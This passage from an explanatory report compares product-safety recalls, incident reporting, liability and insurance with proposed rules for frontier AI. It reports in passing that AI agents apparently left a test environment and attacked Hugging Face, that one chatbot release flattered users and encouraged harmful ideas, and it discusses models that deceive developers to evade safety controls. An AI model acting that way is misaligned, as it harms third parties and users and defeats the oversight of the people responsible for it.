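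Peloton at first resisted a recall, so in April 2021 the CPSC publicly warned families with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading. Less than three weeks later, the company agreed to recall about 125,000 treadmills and offer full refunds, and its chief executive apologised for the earlier response. Even a warning can be slow, because the agency must normally give a company 15 days to comment before publicly naming its product.

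In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a $19 million penalty for reporting late and for delivering some treadmills after the recall. The law caps penalties at $120,000 for one violation and $17.15 million for a related series. Executives can also go to prison. Gree USA sold dehumidifiers that caught fire, and in 2023 a jury convicted two of its executives of failing to report the defect. Both later received sentences of more than three years.

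### Recall response rates and bans

Most owners never respond to a recall. At a 2017 workshop, the CPSC reported that over several years of recalls, companies had corrected about 65 per cent of all recalled items but only about 6 per cent of those that had already reached consumers. The overall rate was higher because shops can easily return unsold stock. The 6 per cent figure probably overstates the remaining danger, since some owners throw a product away without telling anyone. Car recalls reach a far larger share of owners because states register vehicles and manufacturers must write to the registered owners.

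The CPSC's last resort is a ban. Lawn darts were heavy and metal-tipped, and players threw them at a target on the grass. From 1970 American law allowed their sale only as a game for adults, with a warning label, but children kept using them. The CPSC estimated that they had sent about 6,100 people to emergency rooms in nine years, most of them children. After a dart killed seven-year-old Michelle Snow in California in 1987, her father campaigned for a ban, which took effect in December 1988. The ban ended legal sales but did not remove the darts people already owned. In 1997, after another child was injured, the CPSC again asked owners to destroy them.

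In the EU, when one country's authority posts an alert on Safety Gate, authorities in the other countries check whether the product is sold there too. Authorities posted more than 4,000 alerts in 2024. Companies must report serious accidents through a linked website. In a recall, they must normally offer consumers a choice between at least two remedies, such as a repair or a refund.

### The CPSC in late 2026

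The CPSC is small for the number of products it oversees. According to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions*, the agency's last full appropriation, for 2024, was about $151 million, and the administration asked for $135 million for 2026. Consumer Reports estimates that the full-time staff has fallen from 546 in 2024 to 459. The 2026 budget request also uses 459, so the figure may be a planned staffing level rather than an actual headcount. The administration also wants to move the agency's work into the health department, which would require an act of Congress.

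Congress designed the CPSC as an independent commission of up to five members, with no more than three from one party. In May 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats without giving a cause. One of the two remaining Republicans resigned that August, after both had voted to delegate nearly all the agency's authority to the chairman. The other, Peter Feldman, then ran the agency alone for about a year, although the statute requires three commissioners for normal business (Mondaq, *No Quorum No More?*, 2026). Two more Republicans joined by September 2026, which restored the quorum (CPSC, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026). In November Trump nominated Feldman for another seven-year term.

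The CPSC is now much less independent. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules FTC Commissioner Can Be Fired* (2026) predicts that the same reasoning will uphold the dismissals of CPSC commissioners.

It is harder to say whether the agency has become weaker. Mondaq's *Senate Begins Process To Approve Nominations* (2026) reports that Brien Lorenze, then the agency's executive director, told senators in June that monthly recalls had risen by 73 per cent and takedowns of online listings by 208 per cent. He was seeking confirmation as a commissioner at the time. NewsChannel 5's *Consumer Reports investigation finds federal product safety agency shrinking* describes setbacks, including a stalled or withdrawn rule for portable generators and the loss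 of the official who helped injured families. The agency says such critics are "measuring the wrong things". But only about one consumer in sixteen responds to a recall, so a rule that prevents the defect is worth much more than an extra recall notice.

An AI regulator with the power to stop models would face the same questions about staff and independence. After *Slaughter*, Congress would struggle to create an AI agency whose leaders the president could not dismiss. The president might then protect a favoured company from a shutdown order or use one against a company he disliked.

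### Reporting an AI incident

Frontier AI laws also require companies to report incidents, usually within a longer deadline than the CPSC sets. The details below on Illinois and California come from National Law Review, and those on the FRONTIER Act come from the bill's text on Representative Lori Trahan's website.

| Rule | What the company must report | To whom, and by when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
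| Consumer Product Safety Act | Violations of safety rules, and defects that could create a substantial hazard | CPSC, 24 hours | $120,000 per violation; $17.15 million for a related series |
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
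| SB 315, Illinois | Critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and attorney general, 72 hours; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incidents, including any loss of control | Commerce Department, 72 hours; law enforcement within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation per day |
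| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office, "without undue delay" | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's code of practice sets more precise deadlines for the companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

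The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls a high bar. Even if nobody is hurt, a company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An AI developer in California therefore usually does not have to report a near miss, whereas a toaster maker must report a defect that could start a fire.

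The FRONTIER Act would correct much of this by making any loss of control reportable, even if no one is injured. But it does not define "loss of control", so developers might disagree about whether they had to report a model that briefly exceeded its permissions. The bill would also let the public submit reports, as consumers already can to the CPSC.

A short deadline is useful only if the developer notices the incident. OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so even a 72-hour rule would have allowed it to report ten days after the attack ended. Peloton, by contrast, had the complaints but failed to pass them on. A deadline with heavy penalties can do more to prevent that kind of failure.

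California's penalty is small for the companies it applies to. A developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for these penalties, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. The European maximum for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover would be €600 million. California officials could bring several charges for repeated failures, but the state's fine alone gives a large developer little reason to report something embarrassing.

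### Powers to stop a model

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall it. The AI Act calls this a request, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the developer and make any promised fixes binding. This resembles the negotiation behind most CPSC recalls, except that the Commission can apply much more financial pressure.

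The FRONTIER Act would give the US Secretary of Commerce a faster and wider power. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill sets out a timetable:

1. On a preliminary finding, the Secretary issues a provisional order. The developer gets advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
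2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. Before then the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings or let the developer resume.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only on new findings about the facts at that time.

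Courts could not normally block a provisional order. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington but would have to obey it in the meantime unless the court suspended it. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

The CPSC has no power this quick, but aviation regulators do. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every American Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order, three days after the second crash and later than regulators in China and Europe. By then it knew that two aircraft had crashed in similar ways. The Secretary of Commerce would have to find that a catastrophe was impending, perhaps before any comparable accident, and waiting for evidence as clear as two crashes might mean acting too late. Because the bill sets such a high threshold for catastrophic harm,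 it would probably not have allowed an order over the summer's hacking incidents.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has moved towards giving the state a similar power. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, a feature often called a kill switch. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to reconsider the idea. Their recommendations, published in November, would let state officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill in the House of Representatives, is named after the same idea.

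A Californian shutdown order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), relaying an Anadolu Agency report, says that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The emergency services office would investigate after every order. Because the risk of losing human control would be sufficient grounds, California could act earlier than the federal bill would allow, before anyone can predict a particular number of deaths.

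CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the same recommendations would shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The demonstration may be the most useful part, because a shutdown order achieves little if the company doesn't know where all the copies of its model are running. None of this is law yet. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block the shorter deadline, because it stops states from adding incident-reporting duties. Its list of protected subjects doesn't clearly include shutdown orders.

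The federal government has already restricted access to frontier models without any of these powers. CSIS recorded an export control directive of 12 June 2026 that cut off non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls govern who may receive a technology and do not require a finding that a product is defective. They can leave domestic users unaffected, whereas a recall removes a dangerous product from everyone who has it.

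The FRONTIER Act would limit this kind of improvisation by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order that bypassed the procedure. But the government might still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

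### Recalling a hosted model

A company can recall an AI model that it hosts. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged harmful ideas. It began replacing that version with an older one three days later, and users did not have to do anything.

Makers of connected products can already do something similar. As part of its recall, Peloton sent its treadmills a software update that locked them after each use. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million American cars to add safeguards to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and delivered the change over the internet. Less than five months later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked, because updated cars were still crashing. Being able to update every product helps a great deal, but the company still has to know what is wrong. AI developers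 often do not know why a model misbehaves, so they may have to restore an older version or switch the model off.

Switching off a model also leaves its earlier effects in place. A person who has received instructions for making a weapon still has them, and a malicious program the model installed on someone's computer keeps running until someone removes it. A thief who has copied the weights can keep using them.

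A sudden shutdown might also endanger people who had nothing to do with the fault, if hospitals or power companies have come to depend on the model. The FRONTIER Act would therefore let the Secretary restrict particular users or uses without shutting down the whole model. Toaster recalls rarely raise this problem, but drug regulators know it well, because patients may need a faulty medicine until a replacement is available.

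### Recalling published weights

Someone who downloads open weights can run the model on their own hardware without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the original file, but it cannot switch off other people's copies or force those people to install a safer version, and it often does not know who they are. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week of the announcement someone had leaked them online, and Meta's takedown requests could not remove all the copies.

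The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to write an order that reaches every copy of a model once people have downloaded its weights. An emergency order under the Act would cover modified versions of the model and, in many cases, later models trained on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights a month earlier and worked alone. Congress could outlaw possession of the weights, but police would then have to search private computers for a file that its owner can rename, encrypt or send abroad in minutes.

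The DeCSS case is a precedent for trying to withdraw software that people have already copied. In 1999 programmers published DeCSS, a short program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. American courts ordered a hacker magazine to remove it from its website, but the program stayed in circulation because other people had already copied it widely, and some even printed the code on T-shirts.

Printed gun designs followed a similar course. In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published files for a plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. A few days later the State Department used export controls to demand their removal, but users had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times. A person with the files must still print a gun and find ammunition, and each printed gun is a physical object that police can seize. Running a very large AI model also takes expensive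 hardware, which limits who can use it, but smaller models run on ordinary computers.

A pathogen can be recalled after release in some cases but not in others. In 2005 health authorities learned that a supplier had sent samples of H2N2, the influenza strain behind the 1957 pandemic, to several thousand laboratories in 18 countries as part of a routine test kit. Laboratories destroyed nearly all the samples within weeks. The recall worked because the supplier had a list of recipients, and they were professionals who did not want to keep a pandemic virus. By contrast, an H1N1 influenza strain that had disappeared about twenty years earlier returned in 1977, probably through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. It circulated worldwide for decades, and no authority could have recalled it.

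A developer that gives weights only to known customers under contract is in much the same position as the laboratory supplier, while one that posts them publicly is closer to the 1977 case. Weights are easier to contain than a virus in one respect, because they do not spread by themselves. But people who survive a virus gain some immunity to it, whereas each copy of a model stays as capable as it was at release.

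Authorities can still reduce the harm by protecting potential targets. In April 2017 hackers published a tool, apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency, for breaking into computers running Windows. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw the month before, but many organisations had not installed it, and in May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to hit more than 200,000 computers. Software companies could likewise fix the weaknesses an open model can exploit, and DNA suppliers could check orders more strictly. WannaCry suggests that many organisations would be slow to adopt such protections.

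Regulators can have the legal power to recall publicly released open weights, but such a recall cannot work. This is the second way a rule can differ in kind from existing regulation. Pathogen law avoids this problem by restricting possession, so it does not depend on recovering an organism afterwards. Current AI rules barely restrict possession. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing a model's weights may count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new transparency report, but the developer could publish the report and the weights together. A rule could instead require a period of hosted use before the weights are published, so that the developer could still withdraw the model if a serious fault appeared.

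## Who pays when a product or an AI system causes harm

A recall can protect people who have not been hurt yet, but it does not compensate those who have. They get compensation mainly through private lawsuits under product liability law.

### Defects and strict liability

For a long time, an injured buyer usually had to prove that the maker had been careless, although most of the evidence was inside the maker's factory. American law changed in 1963 with the case of William Greenman, who was hit on the forehead by a piece of wood that flew out of his power tool. California's Supreme Court held that a maker must pay when a defect in its product injures someone, even if no one was careless. Most other states adopted this rule, known as strict liability, and the European Community followed in 1985.

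Britain's version is the Consumer Protection Act 1987. According to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026), the Act grew out of the thalidomide scandal. Its two justifications were that makers can absorb losses better than consumers, through insurance or higher prices, and that injured people struggle to prove fault.

American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A cot has a manufacturing defect if it leaves the factory with a cracked slat, unlike the others from the same line. It has a design defect if the slats on every cot are too far apart. It has a warning defect if older babies can climb out and the maker does not tell parents. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury.

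Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects. For a design defect, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. Nearly all AI cases will concern design or warnings, because every copy of a model's weights is the same, so no copy has a flaw that the others lack. A claimant could argue that a model has a manufacturing defect when its behaviour departs from its developer's published rules, but it is unclear whether courts would agree.

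### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and counts software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive covers software however the company supplies it, so it covers a hosted chatbot even though the customer never receives a copy.

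A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person has a right to expect. Judges must consider, among other things, how the maker presents the product, how people might foreseeably use it, and whether it can keep learning after release. This test is easier to apply to car brakes than to a chatbot. Everyone expects brakes to work, but many people know that chatbots make things up, and a developer's constant warnings may reduce the safety that users have a right to expect.

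Suppose a chatbot sold as a health adviser tells a woman to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and her kidneys fail. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of dosing questions. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also make the company present the evidence in a form she can understand. The court must then presume that the chatbot was defective in any of these cases:

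- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- She shows that the chatbot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the chatbot was defective and her injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but this may be hard for a developer that cannot explain its model's answer. Under the old rules, that lack of explanation would mostly have hurt the claimant.

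National versions already differ. The law firm Jones Day reports that Sweden interprets the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice. Sweden and Finland have also dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulty test, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

Under the directive, a maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software still under its control, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A developer that hosts a model controls it throughout, so the developer is responsible for the current version as well as the one it launched.

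People harmed by open-weight models are in a weaker legal position. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model and supplies it commercially is liable as a manufacturer. But if a hobbyist removes a model's refusals and posts the result for free, a victim may have nobody to sue under the directive unless the original model was defective.

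Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of private data. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not have claimed under these rules after the July attack. A manufacturer is also not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. However, "putting into service" includes the first commercial use in the EU of a product that nobody has marketed, and a company that builds a product for its own use counts as its manufacturer. A developer that used an unreleased model in a European office might therefore owe compensation to someone the model injured. Courts would have to decide whether running a test counts as commercial use.

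Many countries are late in writing the directive into national law. In November 2026, Eversheds Sutherland found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, while 13 member states, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. An individual normally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so some victims may have to rely on the old national rules for a while.

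In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany this directive and help people who had to prove fault under national law. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, while reconsidering whether Europe regulates too much. This leaves a gap for harm that the product rules do not cover. For example, a job applicant rejected by biased software may lose income, but she has no injury or damaged property, so she must rely on national law and the rules against discrimination.

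### Britain's proposal to share the risk

The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, but reform there may be similar. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, published on 8 October 2026, provisionally proposes treating software, AI systems and design features of social media as products. The commission recommends law reform for England and Wales but cannot change the law itself. Its consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish a final report late that year.

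Its most original idea is for cases where a defect is exceptionally hard to prove. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes a company's choice between accepting the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50 per cent, and trying to rebut a presumption that the product was defective. Suppose full damages are £100,000 and the company thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of losing the argument about the defect. Contesting it has an expected cost of £70,000 plus legal fees, so the company would do better to accept and pay £50,000. If it put its chance of losing at 20 per cent, it would probably contest the defect.

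A company that admitted that its product was defective could still deny that the defect caused the injury. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) notes that the commission, unlike the EU, proposes no presumption of causation, although it asks for views on one. The lack of a presumption could be decisive in cases of psychological harm, which often has several causes.

The consultation also asks whether AI models, as well as the systems built on them, should count as products. The answer affects whether a frontier developer would have to pay for harm caused by another company's app that uses its model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a British parliamentary report, says large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the companies that deploy their systems, although those companies are often less able to prevent harm.

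### Is a chatbot a product in American law?

In the US, who pays depends largely on state law and individual judges. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled against two mushroom hunters who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten what they picked and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them much like a compass, and suggested that faulty software might be one too.

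Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies raised the same question about a chatbot. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it.

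Her distinction works well for age checks but is much less clear for a model trained to be agreeable, because that part of the model's design consists of what it tends to say.

*OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the claimants amended their suits and that in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended suits too.

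IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more suits, filed in San Francisco, that plead product liability along with negligence and other claims. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, and the other two allege that ChatGPT caused psychosis. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), they allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. Consumer protection law usually covers services as well as goods, so these suits may succeed even if judges decide that a chatbot is not a product.

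A pending bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design or missing warnings. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. Victims cannot sue under California's SB 53, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

### Does autonomy break the chain from maker to harm?

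Leicht thinks that product liability will fit AI less well as systems become more autonomous. With an ordinary tool, the user is to blame for misusing it, and the maker is to blame if it causes harm when used as advertised. He expects this division to stop working for AI agents because some will go rogue, some will act for many users at once, and others will have instructions so vague that they are not clearly acting for anyone.

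He credits Ball with a related objection to strict liability, which is that a developer cannot predict in much detail what an advanced system will do. Strict liability makes products safer only if the maker can reduce the risk, so a developer that cannot may stop deploying its systems.

The law already makes people pay for harm caused by others who make their own decisions. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even though employees are more autonomous than any current AI agent. A tiger's keeper is liable if it mauls someone, even if the keeper was careful. Under the traditional common-law rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only after learning that the dog is dangerous. After the July attack, OpenAI could hardly claim not to have known that its agents might leave a test environment.

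None of these rules requires anyone to predict a particular act. A zoo does not know when a tiger will attack, but it can build a higher fence, which economists call a change in the level of care, or keep fewer tigers, which they call a change in the level of activity. Strict liability encourages both, so it can be useful even when a developer knows of no further precaution, because it still gives the developer a reason to offer the system to fewer people or let it do less.

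Ball's worry does have a sound economic basis. A developer under strict liability pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit, since much of the value of a medical discovery, for example, goes to patients. The developer might therefore withhold a system that would do far more good than harm. This is an argument for limiting liability or subsidising useful systems, but it does not show that autonomy makes the developer less responsible.

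American courts also apply strict liability to activities that stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care, such as blasting. This rule probably does not cover chatbots, because it excludes activities in common use. It fits testing hacking agents better, since only a few companies do that and the people at risk have not agreed to it.

Under European law, a maker is not liable for a defect if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed it. That time includes the period when the product remains under the maker's control, so a developer that still hosts a model may lose the defence once researchers have published the fault. Countries can restrict the defence. Jones Day found that Germany and Sweden planned to keep it, while Finland would continue to do without it. Such a defence can greatly reduce protection for people harmed by a product, as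 thalidomide's makers might well have been able to use it.

### Liability for what users do

The Florida State University suits concern a person who chose to kill. American courts often hold that such a choice breaks the causal link between a seller and an injury, unless the seller could have foreseen the crime. Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, argues that makers should normally pay anyway.

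Wentworth says some users of any popular product will be careless or malicious, and telling them to behave will not change that. Usually only the maker can reduce misuse across all users, by changing the design. Liability also lets a maker keep selling a risky product if its value exceeds the damage. If Adobe had to pay for fake driving licences made with Photoshop, he expects it would charge slightly more for the program and try to block edits to licences.

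His main real-world example is workers' compensation. American factory workers once bore most of the cost of their own injuries, and serious accidents were common. New laws made employers pay for nearly every workplace injury according to a fixed schedule, and workers gave up the right to sue for more. Employers fitted guards to machines and enforced safety rules, and accident rates fell. The example supports his view of carelessness well. But an employer can supervise its workers, and their injuries are limited in size and frequent enough to count.

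Readers replied that malice is a different problem from carelessness. Criminals, unlike careless users, try to get around safety features, so each safeguard against them costs more and achieves less. One reader argued that victims can often protect themselves more cheaply, since putting an heirloom in a vault is easier than making a backpack that cannot carry stolen heirlooms.

Wentworth then refined his proposal so that the maker would compensate the victim but could recover the money from the culprit, bearing the loss only when the culprit could not pay. He gave guns as the central case, because one person with a gun can do far more damage than they could ever pay for. A 2005 US statute does nearly the opposite, protecting gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

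The new EU directive takes a middle position. A maker is liable only if its product is defective, but a third party's part in the harm does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes. A developer would therefore not have to pay for every crime that involves its model, but it might have to pay in full if weak safeguards made the model defective.

Another reader asked whether Wentworth's approach meant that the 11 September attacks should have bankrupted Boeing. One reply estimated the cost at about $500 million, based on a typical life insurance payout of $150,000 for each of the 3,000 people killed. The US Department of Transportation values a life at about $13 million, which would bring the deaths alone to $39 billion. That is about a quarter of Boeing's value, which the reply put at $150 billion, and it leaves out the destroyed buildings.

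### Harms larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it owns, which weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected cost to society is:

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

The company can lose only its own value, so its expected cost is:

0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

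A $500 million safety measure that removed the risk would be a bargain for society, but the company would lose money by adopting it. The company would also gain nothing from cutting the possible damage from $100 billion to $30 billion, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

The largest AI developers are worth far more than $20 billion, so it would take a larger disaster to leave them unable to pay. But much of their value reflects investors' hopes for future profits, and it could collapse after a catastrophe, just as the claims arrived. The European Union's directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent makers but does not require them to.

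One possible solution is to make companies pay before a catastrophe happens. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have caused an enormous one. The Hugging Face attack might qualify. Wentworth opposes punitive damages because he thinks they turn liability back into a ban, but he assumes that the company could pay for all the harm it might cause. Weil's proposal would be hard to apply because a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen.

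### When insurance can act as a regulator

Compulsory insurance is the usual solution when people cannot pay for the harm they cause, and most countries require it of drivers. If the $20 billion developer had to insure itself for the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be about $1 billion, before the insurer's costs and profit. A precaution that cost $300 million and halved the risk would then save the company $500 million in premiums. Without insurance, the same precaution would reduce the company's expected losses by only $100 million, so the company would have no financial reason to take it.

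Insurance encourages precautions only if the insurer notices them and lowers the premium. Otherwise it makes matters worse, because a company that no longer bears its own losses has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can inspect clients, base premiums on each client's risk, charge deductibles, and refuse to cover clients who ignore safety rules. But insurers have also underpriced coverage to win customers, and some have encouraged clients to comply only on paper or hide information.

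Trout thinks insurance has the most potential for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers can stop using a product that injures them, which already gives its maker a reason to be careful, but strangers have no such influence. He proposes compulsory cover for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. Developers would all have to buy it from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own together, so that they could not choose the most lenient one. He would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would stay with the company. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the idea, although he says it did not fund the research.

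Nuclear power is the closest precedent. In 1957 private insurers would cover only $60 million per American plant, so Congress limited operators' liability and added $500 million in government cover. Today each plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the country's operators must contribute up to about $160 million for each of their reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to give victims more.

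When nuclear plant operators share the cost of accidents, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and its ratings now affect the premiums that their mutual property insurer charges. Frontier AI also has only a few large companies, and an accident at one could damage them all, so a similar arrangement is plausible.

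But the cap weakens the incentive. If the developer in the example had to insure only $16 billion and owed nothing more, halving the risk would save it $80 million in premiums, even less than it would save without insurance. The United States can accept this for reactors because it also licenses and inspects them. Removing the cap does not help if the company cannot pay. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability but required the owner of the Fukushima plant to hold only ¥120 billion in cover. The government later put the cost of the 2011 disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, about 180 times that cover, and the state had to rescue the company.

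An AI insurer would also have to set premiums without a record of past catastrophes. It could begin with what it can check, such as how well a developer guards its model weights and isolates its tests, and charge more where these protections are weak. To check these, it would need the kind of access to staff and records that the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers. It would have to cap its cover at a sum it could pay. A pandemic that cost trillions of dollars would exceed any realistic cap, so for that risk governments would still need safety rules that apply before the harm occurs.

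## How product rules are enforced across borders today

Most toys sold in the United States come from China, where American officials have no authority over factories. But they can stop the goods at the border and penalise the company that imports them.

### An imported toy, from factory to shelf

Suppose an American company orders 10,000 painted wooden trains from a factory in Guangdong.

1. The company sends samples to a laboratory that the CPSC accepts, which may itself be in China. The laboratory tests the paint for lead and checks that no small parts come off.
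2. The company, as the importer, issues a certificate based on the results. It states that the trains meet the American rules for children's products.
3. When the container arrives, the importer files the certificate data with customs. Akin Gump's *CPSC Rule Mandates eFiling of Certificates of Compliance for Imported Consumer Products* (2026) explains that since 8 July 2026 importers have had to do this electronically.
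4. The CPSC uses the data to choose which shipments to examine. If the trains fail a test, officials can refuse them entry, and the importer normally has to destroy them or send them back.
5. Trains that pass, or that nobody examines, go to the shops with a label identifying the maker and the batch. If one later proves dangerous, the importer must report it and pay for the recall.

The Chinese factory has a reason to follow American rules, because the importer will not keep buying trains it cannot sell. No American official enters the factory, and the Chinese government does not have to cooperate.

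In August 2007 Fisher-Price, a Mattel brand, recalled about 967,000 toys because a Chinese contractor had used lead paint. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission could not fine the contractor, but Mattel later paid a $2.3 million penalty. In 2008 Congress began requiring laboratory tests for children's products.

The EU similarly requires most consumer goods made elsewhere to have a responsible company or person in the EU who keeps the safety documents and answers to the authorities.

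### Inspecting factories abroad

A laboratory can find lead paint on a finished toy, but testing a sample of pills reveals little about the next batch. The FDA therefore also inspects foreign factories that make medicines for the American market. It has no right to force its way in, but US law treats a drug as adulterated if its factory refuses or delays an inspection, so the FDA can keep the factory's products out of the United States.

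Foreign inspections work only if inspectors visit the right factories. In 2008 the FDA linked contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, to about 80 American deaths. The agency had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the active ingredient, because staff had confused it with another plant with a similar name.

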